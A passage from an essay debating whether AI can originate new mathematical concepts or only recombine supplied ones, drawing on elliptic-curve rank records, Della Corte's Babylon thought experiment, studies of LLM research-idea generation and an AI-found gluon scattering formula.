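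The elliptic curve records are a clearer case of search. An elliptic curve is the set of solutions to an equation such as y² = x³ − 2. One solution is x = 3, y = 5. Drawing the tangent to the curve at that point leads to another solution in fractions, with x = 129/100, and repeating such steps gives infinitely many. The *rank* of a curve is the number of independent starting points needed to generate its infinitely many fractional solutions. In 2006, the mathematician Noam Elkies found a curve of rank at least 28, and by the summer of 2026 the record had risen only to at least 29. Between August and November, AI-assisted searches raised it to at least 32. Existing mathematical language could already describe the new curves, and the searches made it possible to find them. Nobody knows whether ranks have a limit, and finding more examples cannot prove that they don't.

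### An AI in Babylon

The mathematician Alessandro Della Corte thinks that successes of this kind tell us little about where mathematics comes from. In *All the math we will not see* (2026), he imagines that Babylon had today's AI technology in 600 BC and that engineers trained a model on all the mathematics of the time. He doubts that anyone would expect it to work out how floating paraboloids balance, as Archimedes did, or to find the curve down which a bead slides fastest. He then asks whether a model trained in London in 1550 could come up with several inventions of twentieth-century mathematics. He argues that we find this implausible because we know how much happened in between, and that people who predict AI will take over mathematics forget that future mathematics may be just as far from what we know now.

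Della Corte's explanation is that mathematics draws on existing mathematics, stimuli from the world, and the mathematician's own mental work. Gambling, map-making and the study of heat, for example, all led to new branches of mathematics. A model can draw on far more existing mathematics than any person, but he thinks it receives almost no stimuli directly from the world. This resembles Zahavy's argument about physics, though Della Corte emphasizes a whole culture's needs and tastes more than one person's physical experience.

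Nobody has run the thought experiment, so it relies on what we would expect to happen. It also compares one model with many generations of people. Europeans found the curve of fastest descent in the 1690s, after more than two thousand years of new definitions, problems and instruments, and no Babylonian mathematician could have found it. A fairer comparison would involve a large community of models that published results, built on one another's work and received new problems from the world for a very long time. Few people have firm intuitions about what such a community would produce.

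Della Corte himself allows that AI may one day propose meaningful new paradigms. He accepts that in the meantime it can help produce results of the highest technical difficulty, so the proof of the Riemann hypothesis two months later doesn't refute him. He worries that relying on the same few tools everywhere will make mathematics more uniform. He also expects the mathematics that comes from new AI paradigms to be the AI's own rather than a substitute for what people would have created. But a model that goes in a direction people would not have taken is not confined to the concepts people gave it, so this expectation counts against the supplied-concepts argument.

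### Research ideas outside mathematics

Research ideas are usually harder to judge outside mathematics. In August, Claude could discard 650 failed ideas about the Riemann hypothesis because mathematical mistakes can be identified. A proposed experiment cannot be checked in this way until someone carries it out.

Shahhosseini, Marioriyad and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models for Scientific Idea Generation*, review many systems that propose research ideas. They use the philosopher Margaret Boden's distinction between combining familiar ideas, exploring a given space of ideas, and transforming that space. They conclude that current methods mostly combine or explore, and that transformation remains hard to achieve, as we would expect if the supplied-concepts argument were right. But they classify methods largely by how they work, so a system that draws on existing papers counts as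 combining ideas regardless of its output. They acknowledge that these classifications describe tendencies and do not guarantee outcomes.

GoAI (2025) arranges research ideas in a network and lets a model follow the links between them. Its ideas scored 3.83 for novelty, compared with 3.21 for a system that follows a single chain of earlier ideas and 2.44 for a model with an ordinary prompt. The overall scores, which also cover qualities such as feasibility, were much closer, at 3.39, 3.27 and 2.70. The novelty scores suggest that organizing known ideas better makes a model's proposals more original, but they come from comparing the systems' ideas with each other, so they don't show whether any idea was new to science. Simply giving a model more relevant papers can make its proposals less original, because it tends to stay close to what it has just read.

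Physicists had long assumed that a certain kind of interaction between gluons, the particles that carry the strong nuclear force, has zero probability at the simplest level of calculation. A team of physicists found that this is false under special conditions and calculated the first few cases by hand, but the formulas quickly became enormous. Anthropic's *LLMs Conjecture, Prove, and Challenge* (2026) describes how GPT-5.2 Pro simplified them, found a pattern and proposed one formula for any number of gluons. Another version of the model proved it after about 12 hours. The formula was new and useful, but it answered a question that people had already defined, and the idea of looking under those conditions came from the physicists and from earlier work by others.

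### When others take up a concept

Most human mathematics recombines known ideas, as AI's successes do. Erdős's grid combined geometry with old facts about sums of two squares, and mathematicians regularly publish proofs that apply one field's methods to another field's problem. Much of the sceptical case rests on this recombination, but if it disqualifies the unit distance proof, it also disqualifies most of what mathematicians do. Gowers wrote that he would have recommended the paper to one of the leading journals without hesitation if a person had submitted it.

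The reply works less well for concepts such as the group, which changed the questions mathematicians asked. But only the work of later mathematicians can show that a concept has done this. Galois died in 1832, his main work appeared in print in 1846, and groups took decades more to become a standard subject. Einstein needed Riemann's geometry almost 60 years after Riemann presented it. In early December 2026, the unit distance proof was less than seven months old and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis was about two weeks old.

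People have begun to build on the first of these. *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem* (2026) appeared in the same month as the disproof. Sawin also tried to extend the method to the number of different distances and to unit distances in three dimensions, but found serious obstacles in both. For the number of different distances, a prime such as 101 would improve the result by a factor of only about 1.01, whereas in the original problem it contributes a factor of at least 2. So far, mathematicians have used the construction mainly to improve the answer to Erdős's question, and it has not led them to a new set of questions.

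People also have to understand a concept before they can adopt it. Pagel describes most of the hundreds of results that OpenAI released in 2026 as unintelligible to people. Tao, whom McBurnett quotes, wants mathematicians to focus less on being first to prove a result and more on *canonicalization*, in which a result is "given its right proof rather than its first proof". A notion buried in millions of lines of proof might become useful only after someone has isolated it, named it and shown where else it applies. That person could reasonably claim part of the credit for it.

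Other models could adopt a new definition from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis without waiting for a readable version. Because Lean records every definition a proof uses, researchers could check whether later proofs, by people or models, reuse it. They could also remove the definition and measure how much longer those proofs become, a test close to the one Cao and Yang propose for new units. A definition that shortened many later proofs would be a useful new concept, even if it had no name in any human language.

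Asking a good new question is harder to measure. People posed all the conjectures discussed here. First Proof, a test of ten unpublished research problems, points out that much of modern research consists of working out what the question is. Gowers expects AI to soon become good at building theories, formulating definitions and asking interesting questions.
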